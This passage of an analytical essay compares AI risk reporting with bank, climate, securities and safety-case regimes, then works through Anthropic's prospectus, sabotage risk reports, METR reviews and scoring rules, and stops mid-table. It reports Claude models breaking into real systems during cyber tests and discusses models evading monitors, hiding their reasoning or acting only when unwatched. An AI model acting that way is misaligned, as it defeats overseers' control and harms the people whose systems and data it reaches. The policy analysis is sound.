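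Supervisors have also examined banks' models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site inspections and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They doubt that having supervisors write the models would help much, because banks would then adapt their lending to whatever the official model missed.

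Back-testing is possible because defaults and trading losses are common. The German data included about 238,000 yearly observations of loans whose estimates affected capital. At the reported rate, about 4,200 of them should have ended in default, but about 6,200 did, and bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 2,000. Now suppose that five AI companies each reported a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that the true figure was 1%. If the risks were independent, there would still be a 60% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 95% if the reports were right. A quiet decade would hardly help a regulator tell an honest industry from one that had understated its risk tenfold. (Whether smaller and more frequent events could stand in for the catastrophe is a matter for scoring rules.)

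The banks' distortions were also modest by the standards of this debate, where sincere experts disagree by a factor of ten or more and cutting an estimate from 1% to 0.75% would make little difference. But banks had years of default records that limited what they could claim, and they still appear to have understated their risk more where outsiders knew less. An AI company has no comparable record to check its estimate against, so the estimate could be much further from what the company believes. However, a filing in California or New York doesn't currently have the direct financial consequences that a bank's estimate does, so AI companies have less to gain from lowering the figure. That would change if a government tied approval or insurance to it.

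A floor would be easier to borrow than back-testing, because it doesn't require a record of catastrophes. A regulator could treat every model above a certain capability as carrying at least a 1% risk, whatever the developer files. A developer would then gain nothing by reporting 0.1% instead of 1%. But the regulator would have to choose the floor without the loss records that bank supervisors have, and a company that really had reduced its risk to 0.1% would still be treated as carrying a 1% risk. Critics made a similar complaint about the original Basel rules, which required the same capital for safe and risky corporate loans. The attempt to fix that problem led to banks estimating their own risks.

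## What climate and securities disclosure tells its readers

Climate disclosure rules mostly let an oil company describe the danger climate change poses to its business without giving a probability. A bank can estimate loan defaults from years of records, but the oil company has no such records of what climate change will do to it by 2050. American securities law treats business risks much as the climate rules do, and in October 2026 Anthropic used that format to tell investors that advanced AI might endanger humanity.

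### What companies have to report about climate risk

Most climate disclosure rules follow a template from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), a group drawn mainly from finance and industry. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set it up in 2015. Two years later the task force recommended that companies report under four headings:

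- governance, meaning how the board and managers oversee climate risk;
- strategy, meaning what the risks could do to the business;
- risk management, meaning how the company finds and handles them;
- metrics and targets, such as its emissions and its plans to cut them.

Under "strategy", companies should also test their plans against several possible futures, which the task force calls scenario analysis. An oil company might work out what its fields would be worth if governments taxed carbon heavily enough to hold warming to 2°C, and what they would be worth if governments did very little. The task force said that scenarios aren't forecasts, so the company needn't say which one it expects. Under the international accounting standard that has since absorbed the recommendations, companies explain how they assess the likelihood of their climate risks, but they don't have to disclose the likelihoods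 they arrive at.

An AI regulator could borrow scenario analysis from climate disclosure. It could ask each developer to suppose that within two years its models can do all the work of its researchers, and to explain what safeguards it would have by then and what would make it stop. The developer could answer without estimating how likely this is. Its answers would be less precise than an oil company's answers about a carbon tax, because the tax has a fairly predictable effect on the value of an oil field and nobody has a comparable model for automated AI research.

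Governments have struggled to keep even these modest requirements in force. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate rule in March 2024, suspended it a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025, so no company has had to comply. California's SB 261 requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $500 million to publish a TCFD-style report every two years. The first reports were due on 1 January 2026, but in November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked enforcement while it considered a challenge. The European Union kept its reporting law but narrowed it in early 2026 to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million, which excludes most of the companies it originally covered.

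The Californian case matters for AI because the challengers, led by the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that the state is violating the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak on a controversial subject. American courts are more tolerant of laws that make companies state plain, uncontroversial facts. An estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction is not such a fact, so a law that required a developer to publish one would probably face the same challenge and might be harder to defend.

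### What disclosure has changed

In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) tested whether companies that publicly support the TCFD disclose what it recommends. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to sort sentences under the TCFD's four headings, and ran it on the reports of 818 supporters. Disclosure had risen only slightly since the recommendations came out. The companies wrote most about governance and risk management, where they could describe their committees, and least about strategy and metrics, which investors need to work out how much money is at stake. The researchers concluded that most of the support was cheap talk and that reporting should be compulsory. Cheap talk is Crawford and Sobel's model of statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and cannot be checked.

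ClimateBERT can detect whether a company covers a topic but not whether what it writes is true, so its results are evidence of omission, not of lying. They are still a warning for AI laws that let companies choose between describing their procedures and describing their risk, because most will probably describe their procedures.

Compulsory disclosure has a better record. Since 2013 the United Kingdom has made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe and found that the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins. The emissions data came from the register of the EU's carbon market, which covered both groups,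 so the British companies couldn't have produced the effect by understating emissions in their own reports.

A French law that took effect in 2016 required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report on their climate exposure. Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021), in *Showing off cleaner hands*, found that these investors reduced their financing of fossil-fuel companies by about 40% compared with investors the law didn't cover.

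A study of mine safety is perhaps closer to the AI case, because the disclosures were written for shareholders while the people in danger were workers. Since 2010, publicly traded American mine owners have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published the same records online. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that violations then fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, compared with mines whose owners didn't file such reports. Reporting embarrassing figures to investors can evidently protect other people too.

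But these studies looked at violations, injuries, investments and tonnes of carbon dioxide, which can all be counted. None of them tested what happens when a company has to publish a forecast. They support making AI developers report countable quantities, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Anthropic has said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety research in one sample week in July 2026, but the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September didn't disclose what the company spends on safety research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A regulator could require that figure every year, and an outsider could audit it.

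### Exxon's projections

Exxon is the best-documented case of a company that had good estimates of a global danger that its products contributed to. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and journal articles, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20°C a decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists at the time. Their average score was 72%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect projection and 0% is no better than assuming no change.

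ExxonMobil's leaders meanwhile told the public that nobody could know how the climate would change. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections were based on unproven models or sheer speculation. ExxonMobil rejects the charge that its public statements contradicted what it knew.

This partly supports compulsory disclosure. If a regulator had asked Exxon's scientists for their estimates, under their own names, it would have received better answers than Raymond gave. But many of the projections were already in scientific journals and agreed with what independent scientists were publishing, so officials didn't lack estimates. The harder problem was that a powerful company was publicly casting doubt on them, and a filing requirement wouldn't have stopped that.

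Exxon's scientists were also projecting a physical quantity from well-understood physics, which AI developers can't do. Anthropic has told investors that its models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. An AI company might file its sincere best estimate and still be badly wrong. The two cases also differ in candour, since Dario Amodei's public estimates are far more alarming than anything Raymond said.

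A later lawsuit against Exxon shows how hard it can be to hold a company liable for telling investors one number and using another internally. Exxon had told investors that it planned for the cost of carbon to reach as much as $80 a ton by 2040. New York's attorney general found lower figures in its internal planning and sued for fraud. Exxon replied that the public figures represented the effect of all climate policies on demand for energy, while the internal ones represented the charges a particular project would pay. In December 2019 a judge ruled for Exxon because the state hadn't shown that a reasonable investor would have been misled. An AI company that filed a lower estimate than it used internally would presumably offer the same defence, unless the state had defined the catastrophe so precisely that both estimates had to refer to the same event.

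### Why a prospectus lists risks without their odds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus with a section on "risk factors". SEC rules require that section to discuss whatever makes the investment speculative or risky, but they don't require the company to state how likely each risk is.

A company has to disclose what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. The company's lawyers therefore have to form some view of the probability to decide what to disclose, but they can leave that estimate out of the document.

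Companies have good reasons to list many risks without giving probabilities. If a prospectus omits a material risk, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Nobody can win a lawsuit over a listed risk that never happened, so a long list protects the company at little legal risk. A stated probability, unlike a warning that a company's models "could" cause a catastrophe, gives plaintiffs' lawyers a number they can attack by comparing it with higher figures in internal emails. Congress has given companies a partial shield for forward-looking statements that come with proper warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public.

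Even speaking candidly about AI risk in general terms carries some legal danger. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements on the subject "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

The SEC has tried to shorten these lists. Since 2020, companies have had to put generic risks at the end and add a summary if the risk section exceeds 15 pages. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also develops AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

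### What Anthropic told its investors

The sentence in Anthropic's prospectus that drew the most attention gives no probability. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if it is misused or allowed to act with a high degree of autonomy. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) prints the sentence in full.

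This is a statement about other people's worries, with conditions attached. It would be true if Anthropic thought the danger negligible, and equally true if it thought the danger overwhelming. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, complains that the existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, accuses the company of "downplaying the danger quite a lot" so as to look like a normal business. For a number, investors had to look elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, sets the warning beside Amodei's own estimates of between 10% and 25%. (Nolan describes these as the probability that AI destroys humanity, although Amodei's 25% covered a broader range of bad outcomes.)

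Readers learn much more from other passages. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed some settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. A reader of this disclosure learns what went wrong and can ask whether it has happened since.

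Research on ordinary companies supports the preference for specifics. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that riskier companies write more about their risks and that investors take account of it, so the sections aren't pure boilerplate. But Bao and Datta (2014) used software to sort risk factors into 30 types and found that about two-thirds of the types had no detectable effect on how risky investors thought the company was. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured specificity by how often companies mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific sections, and analysts seemed better able to judge the company's risk.

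Year-to-year changes may be the most useful part of a disclosure. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) found in *Lazy Prices* that companies that changed the wording of their annual and quarterly reports later had worse share returns than companies that mostly repeated themselves, and that changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Investors were slow to notice, because few people compare a long report with the previous year's. Anthropic will now have to file risk factors every year. If a future report drops one of the conditions from the existential-risk sentence, that change could be more informative than the original sentence.

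### Investors and everyone else

The warnings didn't prevent the largest share offering on record. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Any discount for the danger was probably already in the $83, because Reuters had reported the existential-risk language seven weeks earlier and Amodei had been giving frightening estimates for years. The first-day rise therefore doesn't show that investors ignored the warning or didn't believe it.

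There is also a reason why a share price would barely register the risk of extinction even if every investor took it seriously. Suppose that someone is choosing between Anthropic shares, which will be worth *A* in ten years if humanity survives, and a fund of other shares, which will be worth *B*. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the two choices are worth

(1 − *p*) × *A* and (1 − *p*) × *B*.

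The factor (1 − *p*) is the same on both sides, so the better investment is the same whether *p* is 0.1% or 25%. Not owning the shares is no protection. (A high *p* might persuade people to save less and spend more now, which would affect all investments, but it wouldn't single out the company responsible.)

Shareholders lose money in a smaller catastrophe, but no more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, of which shareholders bear $10 billion and everyone else bears $90 billion. Insurance wouldn't close that gap. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A document that accurately informed investors about their own losses would therefore leave out most of the harm.

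Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for the people its products could hurt. Anthropic already has a legal duty on which it could base one. As a public benefit corporation, it must serve a public purpose as well as its owners, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) acknowledges that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct". Chakravorti's examples are harms that have already happened, such as a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands that flagged innocent people. His statement would be a useful record of past damage, but as he describes it, it wouldn't give the probability of a disaster that hasn't occurred.

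European climate law requires large companies to report both how environmental and social problems affect their finances and how their business affects people and the environment, an approach the EU calls double materiality. A company decides which possible harms to report by considering how severe and how likely they are, but it doesn't have to disclose how likely it thinks they are. An AI risk disclosure should also inform the people a company's business could affect.

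Somebody would also have to enforce the rules on any such document. Only people who bought the shares can sue under the American law on misleading prospectuses, and their claims can in principle add up to the full price of the offering, which in Anthropic's case is more than $81 billion. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk protects everyone, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic therefore has a much stronger legal incentive to avoid misleading investors than to avoid misleading the public.

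## Safety cases written by the company that wants to proceed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to do more than a prospectus, which only has to list the dangers. In several hazardous industries, a company must write a safety case and satisfy a regulator before it can operate. Anthropic has been writing something similar since October 2025, mostly without having to satisfy a regulator.

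### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an oil company claims that a fire on its platform won't kill the people in the living quarters. It might argue that detectors will cut off the gas within a minute, that the wall around the quarters will resist fire for two hours, and that everyone can reach the lifeboats within one hour. The evidence would be test records for the detectors, a furnace test of the wall and a timed drill. A critic can challenge the evidence (the drill took place on a calm afternoon) or the argument (an explosion could knock the wall down before the fire reached it). If the company only rated the risk "very low", the critic would have much less to challenge.

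In July 1988, an explosion broke through the firewalls on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, and 167 people died in the disaster. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and Britain made this compulsory in 1992. Inspectors had previously checked platforms against detailed rules, so an operator could comply with all of them without asking what might destroy the platform.

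Regulators let operators write their own safety cases mainly because operators know their equipment best. Writing the case also makes a company look for its own hazards, and if something goes wrong, the company can't defend itself by saying it followed the rules. These reasons apply at least as well to AI, where the technology changes faster than officials can write rules. The obvious drawback is that the company writing the case wants it to be approved.

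### Nimrod and the 737 MAX

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably ignited on a hot duct. BAE Systems, which manufactured the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competently prepared safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

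Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case already believed this, so they had little reason to search hard for hazards. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

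Boeing's assessment of MCAS, the flight-control software on its 737 MAX, did the job of a safety case, though it wasn't formally one. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing judged that a false activation would not be catastrophic, relying heavily on the assumption that the crew would recognise and correct it within seconds. American accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had checked this in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure, which would also set off a confusing set of alarms. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond, with a result he considered catastrophic. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's employees, and many of the agency's officials didn't know how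 much more powerful the software had become during development.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Defenders of safety cases can say that these were bad examples. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by the people who run the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for risk.

Serious leaks of oil and gas on British platforms fell considerably in the two decades after 1992, and no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since. But companies also replaced old equipment and changed how they trained people, so it is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who reviewed the subject in 2011, found plenty of advice on how to write safety cases but hardly any careful evaluation of whether they help. She worried that people trying to show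 that a system is safe will find what they are looking for, and proposed that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

Perhaps the most striking numbers come from the US Navy, which uses something similar to a safety case. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines outside combat. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, it began to require documentary proof that each submarine could keep the sea out and recover from flooding, checked by auditors who didn't answer to the people running the schedule. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which hadn't been through the full programme. This is decent evidence that the approach works when the claim is narrow, the evidence is hard and the checking is independent. An AI company that wants to show its model isn't working against the company has to support a much broader claim with much softer evidence.

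### Anthropic's first two reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as the models planting flaws in code to help a future misaligned model, or copying themselves out of the company. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

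Most of the reassurance came from the models' limits. Opus 4 often failed at tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The company also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that this gave strong reassurance about plots that require long, careful, undetected work, but less about harm from a single act.

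In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion but not with every step of the argument. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their thoughts before answering, and people can read them. METR thought the model could have misaligned "instincts" too simple to need writing out, which the tests might not reveal. Minor objections fell from 17 in an earlier draft of the review to 9 in the final version, and significant ones from 6 to 3, partly because Anthropic fixed some of the problems before publishing. The review improved the argument but did not change the rating.

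In February 2026, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". It described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a human specialist hours, but still listed the model's limited ability at long software tasks among its reasons for confidence. In August that limitation was no longer one of its main claims. Anthropic had moved from arguing that its models couldn't do complicated work reliably to arguing that they couldn't do it secretly. It had little choice, since customers pay for models that can do complicated work.

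### How the August report divides the risk

The 186-page August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July. Its analysis of misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The company starts with misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of eight listed pathways. It divides this into misalignment it has reason to think exists and misalignment it doesn't know about. It then divides the unknown kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones.

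For each kind,

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented,

and the total is the sum. Anthropic gives these levels:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: people have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No level given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | (see left) | Low |

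The claims that set these factors contain no numbers, so nobody can multiply them. In the middle row, if the harm would be a full catastrophe, a reader who takes "very low" to mean 0.01% and "somewhat low" to mean 10% gets a risk of 0.001%. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 40% gets 0.4%, which is 400 times higher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only if somebody can measure the terms.

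The formula does make disagreements easier to locate. Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat low" in the middle row, for example, because people are unlikely to have dealt with pervasive misalignment that they haven't detected. He also objects to the list of pathways because Anthropic knew the eight dangers in advance and worked on each of them, so its success there is weak evidence about a ninth that it hasn't thought of. Unforeseen dangers matter more as models get better at finding methods that people haven't considered. Anthropic makes separate claims about these dangers and about misalignment that somebody creates on purpose.

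### The claim that models can't hide

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods the company uses to monitor and restrain them. The evidence comes mostly from tests, in which the models did poorly at reasoning without writing down the steps, keeping incriminating thoughts out of what they wrote, disguising their actions and choosing the right moments to act.

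Most of the other claims need this one, because Anthropic often argues that a problem is unlikely on the ground that it hasn't seen any sign of it. Suppose that someone starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is seriously misaligned, and that the company's checks find nothing. If the checks would catch a misaligned model 95% of the time, the suspicion should fall to

(0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%.

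If the model is good at hiding and the checks would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result should lower the suspicion only to about 4%, so it is much weaker evidence than in the first case.

Prevention depends on the claim too. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to attempt harm many times, that some attempts would be monitored, and that somebody would notice at least one. If the monitors catch one attempt in ten, the chance of catching at least one of 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. But a model that can tell when nobody is watching, and acts only then, could make 30 attempts with little risk of being caught.

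So if the claim about covert capabilities is false, the probability of misalignment and the share of harm not prevented both go up. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident in the claim and thinks the risk is 0.1% if it is true and 5% if it is false. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

and 0.5 points of that come from the possibility that the claim is wrong. The regulator would learn more by pressing Anthropic on its confidence in this one claim than by refining its estimates of everything else. Boeing's assumption about pilots played a similar part in its assessment. Anthropic is more open about its own: it lists stronger covert capabilities than it believes among the report's limitations, and says that many of its other claims would fail with this one.

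Some of the company's training mistakes bear directly on the point. By Mowshowitz's account, the August report discloses that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training to a considerable extent. A model whose thoughts affect its grade may learn to write thoughts that look good, which would make them a poorer guide to what it is doing. The report also contains a review by Claude, which raises a related worry about training that could make the alignment tests less reliable. (Having one of the company's models criticise the case for trusting the company's models is a sensible precaution and a very odd form of independence.)

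### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic concluded from its eight claims that the risk from the listed pathways was "very low", but rated it "low" instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, a document about their abilities and safety tests, attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. People at the company raised the rating by judgment rather than by using the formula. Mowshowitz thinks they were right to do so, and points out that they had rated deliberately engineered misalignment "low" anyway, so the total could hardly have been lower.

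In these incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff collecting material for METR found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

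The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February ratings. When Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low", the break-in had already happened, and the company didn't discover it for about another six months. The delay is evidence against the assumption that somebody would have noticed. It doesn't suggest that the model was hiding anything, since the transcripts were there to read. Mowshowitz similarly asks whether the company, having missed this, is sure that it would notice something worse.

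The weapons section had a similar problem. In February, Anthropic had listed the filters that block help with biological weapons among its main protections. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August report discloses an 11-month gap in which those filters were not running on exchanges with contractors, and that it downgrades the company's February verdict. Haddon-Cave would have recognised the mistake of describing safeguards as designed without checking that they are switched on everywhere. In this case, though, Anthropic found the gap and published it before anyone is known to have been hurt.

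The misalignment rating rose between February and August, even though Anthropic had narrowed its definition of the danger being rated. In February, its account of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August version leaves out honest mistakes, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks this excludes much of what has actually gone wrong at AI companies.

### What outside reviewers found

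In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR's sharpest criticism, in its review that May, was that the section on this risk did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, and ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

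METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field. So the rating was probably right, but the published argument for it was poor. A regulator who checks only whether a company's final rating is plausible would miss that weakness, and might trust the same reasoning about a more dangerous model.

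By August, the main issue was partial speed-up. Anthropic's policy now set an early-warning threshold at roughly twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. The public report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

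The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty. METR's own main estimate for the period after October 2025 was 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. But a company that has promised to react at 2 has a reason to describe 1.97 as "not yet". The numerical threshold helped here because METR could calculate how close the company was to it, which would have been impossible with a verbal threshold such as "substantial acceleration".

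The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and speeding up competitors could increase the risk. But the redactions still leave readers dependent on METR's judgement.

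The terms of review have at least improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. For the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions.

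METR has agreed with the overall conclusion in each of these reviews, so nobody knows how the arrangement would work if METR thought the risk was high and a valuable model was waiting for release. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that a nominally independent adviser can still go along with its client. METR's May review suggests that it would be firmer, but it was criticising an argument whose conclusion it shared.

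Anthropic also rewrote a sentence about future risk in response to an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The ratings cover only present models, so such a sentence may be the only place to look for the danger that Hubinger puts at ten per cent.

Mowshowitz disputes many of the August report's arguments but is grateful for it. He had been sceptical of the exercise and now says he was wrong. He would have expected a company like Anthropic to make mistakes at least this bad, and was surprised that it published them. He adds the condition that it isn't leaving out the worst. Such disclosures seem the best argument for the reports so far. The ratings are vague and some of the reasoning is weak, but writing the reports has led Anthropic to disclose a missing filter, several training errors and its doubts about its own main claim, most of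 which it could easily have kept quiet.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

Under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An internal group then reviews whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model, and OpenAI publishes results in a system card. In July 2025, for example, it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. OpenAI thus tells readers that the model may be dangerous without safeguards and that it considers the safeguards sufficient, but it doesn't rate the overall risk that remains, even in words. The framework does define severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

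Google DeepMind also works from thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework requires a safety case review before the public release of any model that reaches one, and for some levels before large-scale use inside the company. In November 2025 it published a separate report applying the framework to Gemini 3 Pro. Such a report shows the public which thresholds a model has reached or come near, but outsiders learn little from an internal review of a safety case unless the company publishes the case.

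In 2025 Mary Phuong and other DeepMind researchers published part of a safety case. They argued that a model can't scheme against its developers if it lacks both stealth and an understanding of its own situation. They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational understanding, and found no worrying level of either in the models they tried. Their claim is narrower than Anthropic's, and other researchers can rerun the tests on a new model. It will also stop applying sooner, because the argument fails for any model that passes the tests.

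## Whether a reporting scheme can reward accuracy

When METR and Anthropic disagree about a risk rating, nobody can prove which of them is right. A regulator could avoid the argument by waiting to see what happens and then charging the company according to how inaccurate its estimate was, using a formula called a scoring rule. Scoring rules work well for forecasts of rain, badly for rare disasters and not at all for human extinction, so most of the promising schemes score something other than the catastrophe.

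### Why honesty gives the best score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.7², or 0.49, if it rains, and 0.3², or 0.09, if it stays dry.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*. The expected penalty is

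*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The report has no effect on the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*. So the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe, which makes the rule "proper".

The logarithmic score is proper too. Its penalty is −ln *r* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. The expected penalty changes with *r* at the rate (*r* − *p*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)), so the expected penalty falls until *r* reaches *p* and rises afterwards. Unlike the Brier penalty, which can't exceed 1, the logarithmic penalty for an event that happens grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

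Both rules require a single number, and a company's leaders may not agree on one. If half of them put the probability at 0.1% and half at 10%, and the company weights both views equally, it gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 5.05%, even though none of its leaders holds that estimate.

### A billion-dollar penalty for a 1% risk

Suppose a developer believes that its new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and files an estimate of 0.01%. The regulator charges it the Brier score multiplied by $1 billion. The logarithmic score has no maximum to multiply, so for comparison the regulator could set the scale so that a company that files 0.01% pays $1 billion after a catastrophe. The developer, which believes 1%, then faces these charges:

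| Rule and estimate filed | Charge after a catastrophe | Charge otherwise | Expected charge |
|---|---|---|---|
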